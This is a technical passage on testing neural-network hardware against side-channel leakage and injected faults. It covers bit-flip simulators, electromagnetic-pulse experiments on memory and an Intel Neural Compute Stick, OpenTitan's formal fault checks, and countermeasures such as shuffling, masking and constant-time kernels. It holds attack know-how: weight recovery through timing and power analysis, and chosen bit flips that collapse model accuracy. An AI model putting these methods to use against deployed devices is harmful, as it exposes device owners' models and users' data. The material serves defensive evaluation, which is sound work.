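The usual measure of how much a device leaks about an input's class is semantic leakage accuracy, which Liu and colleagues define as the fraction of unseen traces for which an attack model predicts the right class. They recorded one run for each of 10,000 pictures, trained and tuned a small neural network on 90% of the traces, and tested it on the rest. Static alignment raised the accuracy from 40.07% to the 43.8% mentioned earlier, though with only about 1,000 test traces, part of this improvement could be luck. A better attack model might score higher on the same traces, so neither figure is an upper limit.

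Kim and colleagues warn that accuracy can be misleading in attacks on keys, and the same applies to attacks on weights. A classifier that identifies the right 8-bit weight only 1% of the time can still help an attacker, because guessing would succeed only 0.4% of the time. The weight is the same in every run, so the attacker can combine this small advantage over thousands of traces until the correct value stands out. If the device processes a picture only once, the attacker has just one trace of it, so accuracy on a single trace is the right measure.

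An average over all classes can still hide a serious problem. If an attack always recognises one of ten equally common classes and can only guess among the other nine, its accuracy is 20%. That is low compared with the results of Liu and colleagues, but if that class is "person at the door" or "abnormal heartbeat", the attacker learns exactly what the user wanted to keep private. The tester should therefore report the accuracy for each class, along with the number of test traces and the device build, since folding and other hardware choices can change the result considerably.

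## Testing how the model behaves under injected faults

A fault test disturbs the device and compares its answers with those from an undisturbed run, whereas a leakage test only observes the device. The team first has to decide whether it is testing for accidents or for attacks. An accident, such as a radiation strike, flips a bit at a random place and time, so the team averages over many random faults to estimate how often they lead to a wrong answer. An attacker chooses the place and time and repeats whatever works, so the team needs to know how much damage the worst fault within the attacker's reach can do.

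### Why a low average failure rate doesn't rule out an attack

A random test needs surprisingly few faults. Guimarães and colleagues use a standard formula for the margin of error $e$ after $n$ random flips among $N$ bits:

$e = t\,\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)(N-n)}{n(N-1)}}$

Here $p$ is the chance that a flip causes a failure, and $t$ is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. Under the most cautious assumption, $p = 0.5$, about 16,600 flips give a margin of error of one percentage point, and a larger network needs hardly any more. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 11.7 million weights, or about 94 million bits in 8-bit format, so this test would flip only about one bit in 5,600.

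An attacker may need to flip only a handful of particular bits. Breier and colleagues cite a simulated attack in which about 13 chosen flips reduced the accuracy of a network with integer weights to almost zero. In a 32-bit floating-point network, a single chosen flip can reduce accuracy by more than 90%. The chance that 16,600 random flips in ResNet-18 include any of 13 particular bits is about 0.2%. A team testing with random flips would therefore report a low failure rate. That rate would be correct for accidental faults, but it would be almost useless for predicting the damage from an attacker who has a copy of the model and can search it for weak bits.

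Most published physical attacks are imprecise, which raises doubt about whether an attacker could aim a pulse at 13 separate bits. Of the 17 earlier entries in their survey, Hommes and colleagues rate 12 as low in precision and 5 as high, where high means that the attacker could reproduce the same change in the data. But they also produced precise, repeatable changes on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller with two inexpensive methods. A team should therefore search for the most damaging faults as well as sampling random ones, and use physical tests to find out which of them an attacker could cause.

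### Flipping bits in the model

The cheapest tests need no special hardware. For *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025), Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues built a simulator on PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. It can flip bits in each layer's inputs, weights, biases, running sums and outputs. Before each run, it picks a set number of bits at random across the network, then flips each one when the calculation reaches that point. This covers activations, the intermediate results that exist only during a run, as well as the stored weights.

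The tests used a small network for handwritten digits and MobileNetV2, a larger one for colour photographs. At the same rate of flips per bit, faults in the biases and running sums did more damage than faults in the other three places. Biases and sums use 32 bits, and the rest use 8. Most sums are far smaller than a 32-bit register allows, so the top bits are normally unused. If a sum is 1,000 and bit 30 flips from 0 to 1, the sum becomes more than a billion. When the device converts it back to 8 bits, the result is 127, the largest possible value, whatever the input was.

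SPINE, the tool by Guimarães and colleagues described earlier, accumulates random bit flips in one layer of the compiled program until an answer changes, then starts again. Accumulating flips is realistic for a device that loads its weights once and then runs for months. The group tested three networks that sort satellite images into six types of land cover and have between 840 and 3,744 weights. They compiled three versions of each network, with 8-bit weights, with 4-bit weights in separate bytes, and with two 4-bit weights per byte. All nine versions were between 98% and 99.3% accurate without faults.

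The layers nearest the input tolerated the fewest flips. For each layer, SPINE also produces a survival curve, which gives the chance that every answer is still unchanged after a given number of flips. A team can use the curve to decide how often to reload the weights. If a layer nearly always survives 20 flips and the team expects one flip a week, reloading once a month leaves a wide margin. But the curve depends on the test set. A round ends as soon as the answer for any test picture changes, so a larger set will make the same network look more fragile.

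SPINE's results for individual bits are harder to interpret. Most unnoticed wrong answers came from flips in the low-order bits of a weight, although these change its value least. Flips in the sign bit caused crashes, which SPINE does not count as wrong answers. Guimarães and colleagues do not explain why a wrong weight, which is only data, would crash a program. A team should check whether these flips also crash its own software before it leaves the high bits unprotected.

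### Flipping bits in the accelerator's circuit

A fault in a circuit rarely appears in the software as a single flipped number. In a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-accumulate units, a wrong bit can travel from unit to unit and corrupt many results. It can also have no effect, for instance when a unit multiplies a wrong weight by an input of zero. An RTL simulation reproduces both effects but is very slow for a complete chip.

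*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this simulation time by simulating the hardware only for the part of the calculation that the fault affects. The network runs in PyTorch until it reaches the chosen layer. ENFOR-SA then passes one small block of inputs and weights to an RTL simulation of the array, flips one bit in one clock cycle, and returns the result to PyTorch, which finishes the run. The RTL simulation uses Verilator, an open-source program that translates RTL into fast C++ code. For the first layer of ResNet-50 on an array of 8 by 8 units, this method took 5.86 seconds, compared with an hour and 16 minutes for simulating the whole chip. Across five array sizes, it was 569 times faster on average, and complete test campaigns took only 6% longer than flipping bits in software alone.

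They injected nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers with 8-bit weights and counted how often the network's first choice of class changed.

| Network | Answers changed by flips in software | Answers changed by flips in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97% | 0.34% |
| Average of all ten | 2.98% | 0.55% |

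Software tests therefore overestimated the danger about fivefold on average, but a team can't correct for this by dividing by five, because the ratio is 11 for DeiT-T and less than 2 for GoogLeNet. A team relying on the software test would also choose MobileNetV2 over DeiT-T, although MobileNetV2 is slightly more vulnerable on this array.

The circuit simulation also shows where the array is most sensitive to faults. Each unit has a control signal that makes it take over the sum from the unit above. If a fault switches this signal on at the wrong time, the error passes down the column, so faults in the upper rows do more damage. Weights move from left to right, so a wrong weight in one of the first columns passes through more units and is more likely to affect a result. A designer who can protect only some units should start with those in the upper rows and first columns.

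These are averages for single random bit flips in the array, but experiments on real hardware show that an electromagnetic pulse can change many bits at once. ENFOR-SA also leaves out the accelerator's memories and central control logic, and Tonetto and colleagues checked its accuracy against another simulator rather than a chip.

### One pulse and four number formats

Breier and colleagues tested how the number format of the weights affects the damage from an electromagnetic pulse. They used four image classifiers, each in 32-bit and 16-bit floating point and as 8-bit and 4-bit integers. They first scanned 800 positions over a 4-megabyte memory chip and chose the most sensitive area, where a pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes. They then loaded the weights into the chip one piece at a time, applied a single pulse and read the weights back. They ran each of the 352 damaged networks on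 an ordinary graphics processor, using 4,096 pictures from 1,000 classes.

The pulse changed between 6% and 7.5% of the bits on average in every format, so differences in accuracy came from how each format responds to errors. The changed bits formed a regular pattern, mostly in the first half of the memory, and the same addresses failed again after restarts and on later days. A simulation that scatters bit flips evenly would not reproduce this pattern.

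The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the networks, depending on which part of the network the pulse hit.

| Network and format | No fault | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.8 |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2 | 0.15 | 68.1 | 54.1 |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2 | 0.07 | 65.0 | 20.2 |
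| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2 | 0.15 | 5.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 6.4 |

Floating-point networks failed almost completely after one pulse. The only exception in the table is the last piece of the 16-bit VGG-11, which holds only 1.4 megabytes. The networks failed because the pulse often set all or nearly all the bits in a byte to 1, which corrupted the exponents of the weights. If all the exponent bits are 1, the number becomes infinite or turns into NaN ("not a number"), the code for an invalid result. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the error spreads from layer to layer. About 1.3% of the 32-bit weights in each piece became NaN. Others became very large, and in one piece of ResNet-18 the largest weights grew from about 1 to more than $10^{38}$. An 8-bit weight can't grow this much because it always stays between −128 and 127.

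In the study's best-known result, 8-bit VGG-11 keeps an accuracy of about 70%, but this applies only to pulses that hit the middle of the network. The middle is mostly one layer of about 98 megabytes. A pulse reaches about 4% of this layer and changes about 0.6% of its weights, and the remaining weights compensate for the damage. ResNet-50 has no layer of that size, and its accuracy fell to 5.2% when the pulse hit the middle. A model on a microcontroller may take up only a few hundred kilobytes, so one pulse could reach all of it, and a team with such a model should not expect it to keep its accuracy as VGG-11 did.

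The study still supports choosing 8-bit integers over floating point. Without faults, the integers reduced these networks' accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, and they were at least as resistant to faults as floating point in nearly every comparison. The case for going down to 4 bits is weaker because, although this saves memory, VGG-11 lost much more accuracy when the pulse hit the end of the network. None of the formats protected the first layers, so a team can't rely on the number format alone.

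These results all come from one type of memory chip, which has no error correction. Because the networks ran on a separate, undisturbed processor, the experiment could not show skipped instructions, faults in running sums or crashes. Breier and colleagues chose this set-up to isolate the effect of the format and left tests on a complete microcontroller for future work.

### Testing a closed device

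Many teams buy an accelerator whose internal design is secret. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) shows how much a team can learn about such a device from outside. The stick is a USB accelerator with no published way to read its internal state, so the testers could only send it images, read its outputs and check whether it still responded.

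They first made about 16,000 exploratory attempts to find sensitive places on the chip. This search deliberately favours settings that cause faults, so they did not use it to estimate rates. They then fixed the position and strength of the pulse and made 256 attempts for each of three networks, once with the pulse one second after the start of the run and once with the pulse one second before it. Each attempt used 512 pictures and ended with a fresh load of the model. They sorted the results into four groups:

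- unchanged, with accuracy within one percentage point of normal;
- a small change, of between 1 and 50 points;
- a collapse, with a loss of more than 50 points that lasts until someone reloads the model;
- a device failure, which needs a restart.

| Network and time of the pulse | Unchanged | Small change | Collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during the run | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
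| ResNet-50, during the run | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, during the run | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, before the run | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, before the run | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, before the run | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

The most dangerous result is a collapse, in which accuracy fell below 5% but the software still reported every run as successful. This occurred in 18% to 31% of attempts. A camera that classifies 20 pictures a second would produce 72,000 unreliable answers if a collapse went unnoticed for an hour. A pulse on the idle device had the same effect, so checking the model only when it loads is not enough. Kučerák and colleagues suggest classifying a known picture from time to time and reloading the model if the answer is wrong. Reloading restored normal accuracy in every case, but a single picture can miss a fault that affects only other inputs.

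Teams should also report more than average accuracy. For ResNet-18, when the pulse came during the run, the attempts that produced answers averaged about 52% accuracy, but hardly any attempt came near that figure because the network was either fine or useless. A fault requirement like the one for the smart camera should therefore also limit how long a wrong state can last. A test that reloads the model after every picture would not measure this duration.

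Pulses on the middle of its weights in the memory chip had barely affected the 8-bit VGG-11, but on the stick the model collapsed in 19% to 29% of attempts. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this to one cause. On the stick, a pulse may damage the weights, the compiled instructions or the accelerator's settings, and the testers could not tell which. They also could not link faults to layers, because their software controlled the timing only to within milliseconds.

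The testers used only one stick, and another may be sensitive in different places. They did not run an equally long series without pulses, but repeating one setting on another day gave nearly identical counts, which makes a chance disturbance unlikely. The percentages come from a place they chose because pulses often changed the accuracy there, so they don't predict how often accidental faults will occur in normal use.

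### How OpenTitan checks its fault alarms

A team that designs its own chip can use formal verification to prove that no fault of a given type has a given effect. Random sampling leaves some faults untested, and simulating every fault in a complex design is practically impossible, as *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Single Event Upsets in a RISC-V Core* (2024) points out. The OpenTitan project, which develops an open-source security chip, uses formal verification to check that a fault cannot change an important output without raising an alarm.

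*SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that injects faults into a circuit's netlist. The engineer selects part of the circuit and states its inputs, correct outputs and the number of simultaneous faults. SYNFI makes two copies of this part and changes gates in one, for example by replacing a gate with a constant 0. It turns the pair into a logical formula, and a solver looks for a case in which the outputs differ and no alarm goes off.

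In OpenTitan's AES block, 10 of 18 possible single faults changed the counter that tracks the encryption rounds. Single faults could also make the block release intermediate data. The developers added redundant copies of the control logic and tested again. In the state they examined, no single fault or pair of faults could trigger the release signal undetected, but a few combinations of three could. Checking about 171,000 pairs took an hour, and 35 million triples took 38 hours on a larger server.

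The hardened control module takes up about four times the area of the original control logic. Nasahl and colleagues also found that an aggressive synthesis setting weakened one of the protections, so that two faults could defeat a design that should have withstood two. Both results are reasons to run the tool on the netlist before tape-out.

SYNFI examines a small part of a circuit over a limited time, but a fault in a processor can stay hidden in a register for thousands of cycles. In *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults*, Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues (2024) solve this by dividing the registers into groups. They prove that a single fault either stays within one group or raises an alarm, and that it cannot corrupt an output unnoticed. If these properties hold from any one cycle to the next, they hold for a program of any length.

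They applied the method to a development version of OpenTitan's Ibex processor. Ibex uses lockstep, in which two copies of the processor run the same program, one slightly later than the other, and an alarm goes off if their outputs differ. The proof failed at first because a single bit could switch the comparison off. They also found 172 places in the register file, the small memory that both copies share, where one fault could deliver the same wrong value to both copies. Their outputs then agreed, so no alarm went off.

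Tollec and colleagues next simulated these faults while the chip ran real programs. None of 122,048 faults got past the signature check in OpenTitan's start-up code, because the software had its own protections. Faults did succeed against all eight versions of a PIN-checking program that researchers use for such tests. The team added a check on register selection and proved that a single fault could no longer pass unnoticed. OpenTitan adopted the change before tape-out, as lowRISC confirms.

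lowRISC has since extended Verilator so that it can flip bits during a simulation. The extended version can run the same fault tests that engineers later carry out on the finished chip with a laser. If the chip fails one of them, they can repeat it in the simulation and follow every signal.

These results concern a processor and cryptography. The multiply-and-accumulate units of an ordinary accelerator raise no alarm, so no comparable proof is possible for them. The method would better suit the accelerator's control logic, such as the counter that selects the next layer, if the designer added a check that can raise an alarm.

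### Deciding what to protect first

The team can use the fault results to rank protections by dividing the damage each would prevent by the resources it uses. Suppose a first layer has 1,000 weights and 10% of random flips in it cause a wrong answer, while a middle layer has 100,000 weights and only 0.5% of flips do. Accidental flips occur 100 times as often in the middle layer, so it causes five times as many wrong answers in total. But protecting a weight in the first layer prevents 20 times as many errors as protecting one in the middle layer. If memory is scarce, the team should protect the first layer. To reduce total errors by more than a sixth, it must also protect part of the middle layer.

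Layer size matters much less for attacks, because the attacker chooses where to aim. The team should rank layers by the worst result found in each and start with the layers that an attacker could reach in a physical test. The first layers rank near the top in both the SPINE and the memory-chip experiments, which is fairly good evidence for protecting them early. The evidence on individual bits is less consistent. SPINE points to the low bits of the weights, while Vinck and colleagues point to the unused high bits of sums and biases, so a team needs its own measurements.

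Instructions need a separate ranking, because skipping a single jump can remove most of a neuron's products. A team could make one as in the simulation of OpenTitan's start-up code, by injecting each fault at each clock cycle and recording the result. That simulation covered 122,048 faults in about two and a half hours. At the same speed, testing 64 fault locations at every cycle of a million-cycle layer would take about eight weeks. A team can therefore exhaustively test a short routine, such as the one that selects the final class, but has to sample the long loops.

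### Training a network to tolerate faults

After a fault test, the team can also change how it trains the model. In fault-aware training, the simulator flips random bits so that the network learns weights that still work when some of them are wrong. Vinck and colleagues trained their two networks this way. With an accepted accuracy loss of one percentage point, MobileNetV2 could tolerate three times as many faults as its normally trained version, and the smaller network could tolerate over 50% more. Neither lost accuracy when there were no faults, and the method needs no extra hardware.

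The method did not work for the biases and running sums. Bit flips changed these 32-bit values so much that training became unstable, so Vinck and colleagues left those flips out and assumed that the hardware protects the values. A team that uses fault-aware training therefore has to ask the hardware designer for that protection, or the improvement may not appear on the real device.

They also used the same number of faults in training as in the test, so each result shows only how a network performs at the fault count it was trained for. The number of faults in a product will vary, so the team should test one trained model over the whole range it expects. All the flips were random and independent, so the training may help little against an attacker who searches the new weights for their weakest bits, or against a pulse that damages the same addresses every time. To find out, the team has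 to repeat the search and the physical test on the retrained model.

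## Turning a finding into a change of model, software or hardware

A failed test shows that there is a problem but rarely shows what to change. A weight might leak because of the way a programmer wrote a loop, the order in which the compiled program stores its results, or a register inside the chip. If the team guesses wrong, it pays for a change and still has the leak. A more reliable procedure has six steps:

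1. Reproduce the result with new traces.
2. Find the cause.
3. Decide whether to change the model, the software or the hardware.
4. Estimate the cost.
5. Change one thing.
6. Measure again under the same conditions.

The same steps work for faults, with new pulses or bit flips in place of new traces.

### Finding the cause

The tester should first reproduce the result, because a false alarm or a loose probe can waste weeks of design work. This means recording new traces of the same build, preferably on a second board as well, and checking that the leak appears at the same point.

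The best evidence for a cause comes from removing it and changing nothing else. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues did this with a masked network on an FPGA in *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*. Their TVLA test, with 1 million traces per group, found leakage only in the input layer. They suspected pixel loading, because the circuit read each pixel while splitting it into random shares. Repeating the test with shares prepared in advance confirmed the cause. The leak depended on the image, not the weights, so whether to fix it depends on which asset needs protection, as with the masked network described earlier.

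The group also tested versions with masking switched off in a single layer, and TVLA detected leakage in that layer. A team can do the same to check that its measurements identify the right layer before redesigning it.

Some causes of leaks can be found from running time alone. Liu and colleagues report that researchers who traced differences in running time between classes to max pooling proposed a constant-time version. If the team has the chip's RTL, a simulation tool such as SPARC can identify the signal and the line of source code behind a leak.

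### Recording a finding

Every record should include the asset, the build, the layer, the number of traces, the result with its margin of error, the stored traces and the attack code. Each specialist also needs different details.

| Who makes the change | What the record should add |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Network layer and weight or class affected, number format, model version, and how much accuracy the product can afford to lose |
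| Firmware engineer | Function and instruction, time after the trigger, compiler version and settings, and whether the running time varies |
| Chip designer | Block or signal, clock cycle, leakage model, folding, synthesis settings and probe position |

A firmware engineer can do little with a finding such as "the first layer leaks". A more useful finding would be that CPA recovered the third weight of the first neuron with 400 traces, using the Hamming weight of the product, at the instruction that writes the product to memory. The engineer can then look for a way to avoid that write.

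### Deciding where to make the change

The cause usually suggests where to start. If a kernel takes a different branch for negative numbers, a programmer can rewrite it. If synthesis has merged two shares of a secret, only the hardware team can separate them. If the total activity of the network differs between classes, retraining or a different circuit may help.

The product and its schedule then limit the choice. A team that buys its microcontroller, or whose own chip is past tape-out, can change only the model and the software. It can also leave the leak unfixed and remove the asset from its security claims.

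A rough estimate of the added running time can rule out some changes before anyone builds them. Suppose ReLU takes 3% of the running time and a safer version takes twice as long. The whole network then takes 3% longer, and the team can compare this with the time it has to spare. Doubling the time for every multiplication would slow the network far more, because multiplications take up most of the running time.

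Changing one thing at a time is slower but makes the result interpretable. If the team changes the number format, the compiler settings and the folding all at once and the leak shrinks, it won't know which of the three to keep.

### One trained network in several FPGA builds

Liu and colleagues tested how much the hardware alone can change the leakage. They used the open-source tool FINN to build one trained image classifier, with 89% test accuracy, in several ways for the same FPGA board, keeping the weights the same. For each build, they retrained the attack that infers a picture's class, for which chance is 10%.

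They first compared the parts of the FPGA that a design can use. A design can store data in small look-up tables or in larger memory blocks called block RAM, and it can do arithmetic with look-up tables or with ready-made multipliers called DSP blocks. The table shows how often the attack identified the right class.

| Arithmetic | Storage in look-up tables | Storage in block RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables | 34.57% | 39.60% |
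| DSP blocks | 38.10% | 39.56% |

Liu and colleagues consider the build that uses look-up tables for both purposes slightly more resistant. They suggest that look-up tables may use less power and so emit less, but say this needs more experiments.

The test set is too small to settle the question. With $n$ test traces and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

$\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}}$

With about 1,000 test traces per build, each result has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the difference between two results has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Three of the four builds are within 1.5 points of each other, so there is no evidence that they differ. The fourth is 5 points below the highest, or 2.3 standard errors, but the largest gap among four builds would be at least that big about 9% of the time even if all four leaked equally.

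The advantage of look-up tables is also doubtful because the attack's score on what is probably the same circuit changed between experiments. All four builds used medium folding, and the one with look-up tables for both purposes processed 1,531.32 images per second. The medium-folding build in the next experiment had exactly the same speed, so the two are almost certainly the same circuit. Yet the attack scored 34.57% in the first experiment and 39.2% in the second. According to the description of the set-up, the probe was in a different position for the look-up-table build than for the other three, which may explain both its low score and the mismatch. This result is therefore not a good reason to choose look-up tables over block RAM.

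The second comparison varied the folding, which determines how much hardware works in parallel on each layer.

| Folding | Class guessed correctly | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| High | 26.6% | 241 |

Accuracy fell by 11 points in the first step and 12.6 points in the second. These drops are about five and six standard errors, so chance in the choice of test images can't explain them.

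A weaker attack might explain part of these results, however. At high folding, Liu and colleagues could pick up the signal only at a different place on the board, where it was weaker and noisier. An attacker with a better probe might get more out of it. The traces also became longer as the circuit became slower, ranging from about 500,000 to 5 million points across all the builds, and a few informative points are harder to find in a longer trace. The attack network had the same four-layer design and about 9,000 traces to learn from each time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this attack works less well at high folding, but weaker evidence that the device leaks less.

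To separate the two explanations, a team should put the same effort into placing the probe and tuning the attack for every build, which is what "the same conditions" means in the last step of the procedure. It should also train the attack with 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 traces. If the accuracy is still rising at 9,000, the attack has not reached its limit and the comparison is premature.

The team could detect smaller differences with more test results, which it can get without new measurements. If it trains ten attack networks and tests each on a different tenth of the 10,000 traces, every trace is used for testing once, and the standard error falls to about 0.5 points.

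Whether high folding is worth the lost speed depends on the product. A camera that classifies 20 pictures a second does not need to reach 3,144, since even the slowest build is 12 times as fast as required. A machine that inspects 1,000 parts a second could use medium folding, but high folding would be too slow. Even high folding misses the 15% limit in the camera requirement, so a team with such a limit would also need another measure.

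### How folding affects the secrecy of the model

Folding that protects a user's pictures can make the weights easier to steal. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* examines an array in which each unit computes a different neuron from the same input. An attacker who wants the weights of one neuron measures the power use of all the units together, so the others act as noise. If $n$ units varied equally and independently, the correlation for the right guess would fall to about

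$\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$

This gives 0.5 for four units and 0.25 for sixteen, and the number of traces needed would grow roughly in proportion to $n$. In the paper's simulations, the signal-to-noise ratio approached zero above 16 units. Higher folding uses fewer units at a time, so it removes some of this noise.

These results apply to total power use or emission measured from a distance. A small probe close to one unit picks up less signal from the others, so parallel hardware protects less against an attacker who can open the chip's package. Still, a team that raises the folding to pass its input-class test should repeat its weight test before accepting the new build.

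The folding itself can leak. Meyers used voltage sensors on the FPGA to record traces from 26 combinations of network and folding. He trained a classifier on one board and tested it on another of the same type. The classifier identified the folding correctly 98% to 100% of the time, and at least 93% of the time when he heated the second board to 70 °C.

Knowing the folding then helped to reveal the size of the layers. On the second board, a classifier trained only on unfolded layers identified the number of neurons in folded ones 44% of the time. Training on a mixture of foldings raised this to 79%. When Meyers first determined the folding and then used a classifier made for it, accuracy reached 100% in his example with fourfold folding. The classifiers only had to choose among four sizes (16, 20, 32 and 64 neurons), which is much easier than measuring an arbitrary layer. The results still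 support his conclusion that folding is only a minor obstacle to an attacker who wants the architecture.

The degree of folding also affects how much space is left for other protections. In Meyers's set-up, going from fourfold to sixteenfold folding reduced the occupied part of the FPGA from 74.5% to 52.5%, freeing space that a designer could use for a countermeasure. On a chip that is already full, adding a large countermeasure may force the designer to fold more.

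### Comparing the available changes

Besides masking and shuffling, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) lists added noise, which hides the signal, and balanced logic, which makes the same number of bits switch in every operation. Other options are retraining the model and removing differences in running time.

The table compares four changes measured on neural networks or their basic arithmetic. The figures for training come from Meyers. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) tested shuffling in software. *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) built shuffling into a processor, and Dubey and colleagues added instructions for masked inference.

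| Change | Attack before | Attack after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-channel-aware training | 38.7% of recovered images recognised | 22.1% | Under 1% accuracy, no extra running time |
| Shuffling in software | Weight recovered with a few hundred traces | Not recovered with 50,000 | 4% to 10% more running time |
| Shuffling in the processor | 22 to 1,100 traces per weight | Only the first of 16 weights, with 50,000 traces | 4.1% more look-up tables, almost no extra time |
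| Masking with added instructions | Leakage of weights significant after 6,000 traces | Not significant after 1 million | About twice as many clock cycles |

The rows do not form a ranking, because the first concerns users' images, the others concern weights, and each research group used its own device and attack. The trace counts in the third column often show only where the researchers stopped.

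### Retraining the model

Side-channel-aware training changes only the weights, so it suits a team whose hardware is fixed. Training normally calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's errors. A computer can't make this calculation through a physical circuit, so Meyers trained a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the circuit's power trace from an image and a set of weights.

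He first recorded real traces for many combinations of images and weights and trained the surrogate on them. He then froze the surrogate and retrained the classifier to name the right class while keeping the predicted trace the same for every image. To test the result, he reconstructed handwritten digits from new power traces and measured the leakage by how often the original classifier recognised them.

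The original design had its weights built into the circuit, and the classifier recognised 65.75% of the reconstructed digits. For the new method, Meyers had to load the weights from memory during each run so that he could change them without rebuilding the circuit. This alone reduced the figure to 38.7%, because loading the weights hid some of the signal. Retraining reduced it further to 22.07%. Loading the weights from memory therefore accounted for 27 points of the 44-point fall, and retraining for 17. Without the 38.7% measurement, retraining would have seemed far more effective than it was.

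The remaining 22% is still about twice the rate of blind guessing, and the experiment didn't test whether the weights became harder to extract. Meyers presents the method as an addition to other protections. The surrogate models one particular circuit, so a team that changes the folding has to record new traces and retrain the surrogate. If the team also uses fault-aware training, it needs to train for both aims in one run, because retraining for one can undo the gains from the other.

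### Removing differences in running time

A kernel whose running time depends on its data can reveal weights without statistical analysis of power measurements. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan showed this on three small processors in *Leaky Nets* (2021). On one of them, an ATmega328P, ReLU took fewer clock cycles for a positive input than for a negative one.

To exploit this, they set all but one of a neuron's inputs to zero and raised the remaining input from 0 to 255. The total is then the weight times that input, plus the bias. In one example, the weight was about 0.26 and the bias about −50.9, so the total changed sign at an input of 196. The running time of ReLU changed at the same input, so they could infer that 196 times the weight roughly cancels the bias. The running time of floating-point multiplication revealed the significant digits of the weight, and they combined the two measurements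 to recover the weights and biases.

A constant-time kernel does the same work for every input. For a 32-bit integer, a programmer can copy the sign bit into all 32 positions, which gives all 1s for a negative number and all 0s otherwise. The programmer then inverts these bits and applies a bitwise AND with the original number, which gives zero for a negative number and leaves any other number unchanged. The code has no branch, so it takes the same time for either sign. The programmer still has to inspect the compiled program, because a compiler may replace the expression with a branch.

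Making code run in constant time doesn't make its power use constant, and Maji and colleagues warn that statistical attacks may still work after a timing leak is removed. The change is still worth making early because it removes the easiest attack and affects only a few short routines.

Another approach is to randomly vary the timing of the activation functions. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* applies this on a Cortex-M4. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) reports the overhead as 2.8% to 11% for one layer of 4,096 neurons. Removing a timing difference is preferable where possible, because random variation only hides it, and an attacker may be able to average out the variation over many runs.

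### Shuffling in software

Shuffling needs a new random order for every run, and creating that order can leak too. The usual method, the Fisher–Yates algorithm, goes through a list from the end and swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one at or before its position. To choose among seven positions, for example, the program divides a random number by 7 and uses the remainder. Earlier researchers found that the division leaked enough information to undo the shuffle.

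Puškáč and colleagues hide the remainder behind a secret multiplier. Suppose the random number is 23, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The program multiplies 23 by a secret number such as 3, which gives 69, and divides by 7 to get a remainder of 6. An attacker who observes the division learns 6 instead of 2. The program then multiplies 6 by 5, which undoes the multiplication by 3 because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. This gives 30, whose remainder is 2. The program calculates this last remainder by repeated doubling and subtraction, so there is no division to observe. It also adds a random multiple of 7 before the first division to hide the secret multiplier.

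The shuffling method was tested on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller with a network whose first layer had seven inputs. Small layers are the best case for the attacker because they have few products to shuffle. Even so, the attack recovered only the weight's sign from 50,000 traces.

The safer algorithm adds a smaller percentage to the running time as layers grow, because a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ neurons needs about $n$ swaps to create the order but $n^2$ multiplications. It took 4% longer than ordinary shuffling with 100 neurons per layer and 0.49% longer with 1,000. Compared with no shuffling, the overhead stayed between 4% and 10%. The program must also store two lists of secret numbers, each about as long as the largest layer.

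This is probably the most practical option for a team that has bought an ordinary microcontroller and wants to protect its weights. It offers less to a team protecting other assets, because the number of layers and neurons remained visible in the traces and the tests didn't check whether the class of the input leaked. Protection of the weights is also uncertain, because the ADLA study described earlier detected leakage in a shuffled network on the same type of processor.

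### Shuffling in the processor

A team that designs its own chip can move the shuffling into hardware. Narkthong and Xu modified the open-source Ibex processor, adding a small circuit that supplies the order in which a loop handles its products. New instructions use that order, so shuffling adds no instructions to the loop. They also changed the compiler to insert these instructions automatically. The loop must have a fixed length, and its steps must not depend on each other's results, except through a running sum that can be added in any order.

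A circuit that could shuffle thousands of steps freely would be large, so PermuteV starts at a random step and shuffles within small blocks. In a loop of 16 steps with blocks of four, it might start at step 3 and run steps 3 to 6 in random order, then 7 to 10, and so on around to step 2. Neighbouring steps still run close together, which also helps processors that fetch neighbouring data in advance.

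Narkthong and Xu attacked a loop of 16 multiplications with up to 1 million traces. Assuming the attacker already knew the preceding weights, they recovered 10 of the 16 weights with blocks of four and 4 with blocks of eight. An attacker without that knowledge recovered only the first weight. That weight was easier to recover with blocks of eight, which took 5,238 traces, than with blocks of four, which took about 50,000. Longer loops gave better protection, and from 48 steps the two block sizes performed equally well.

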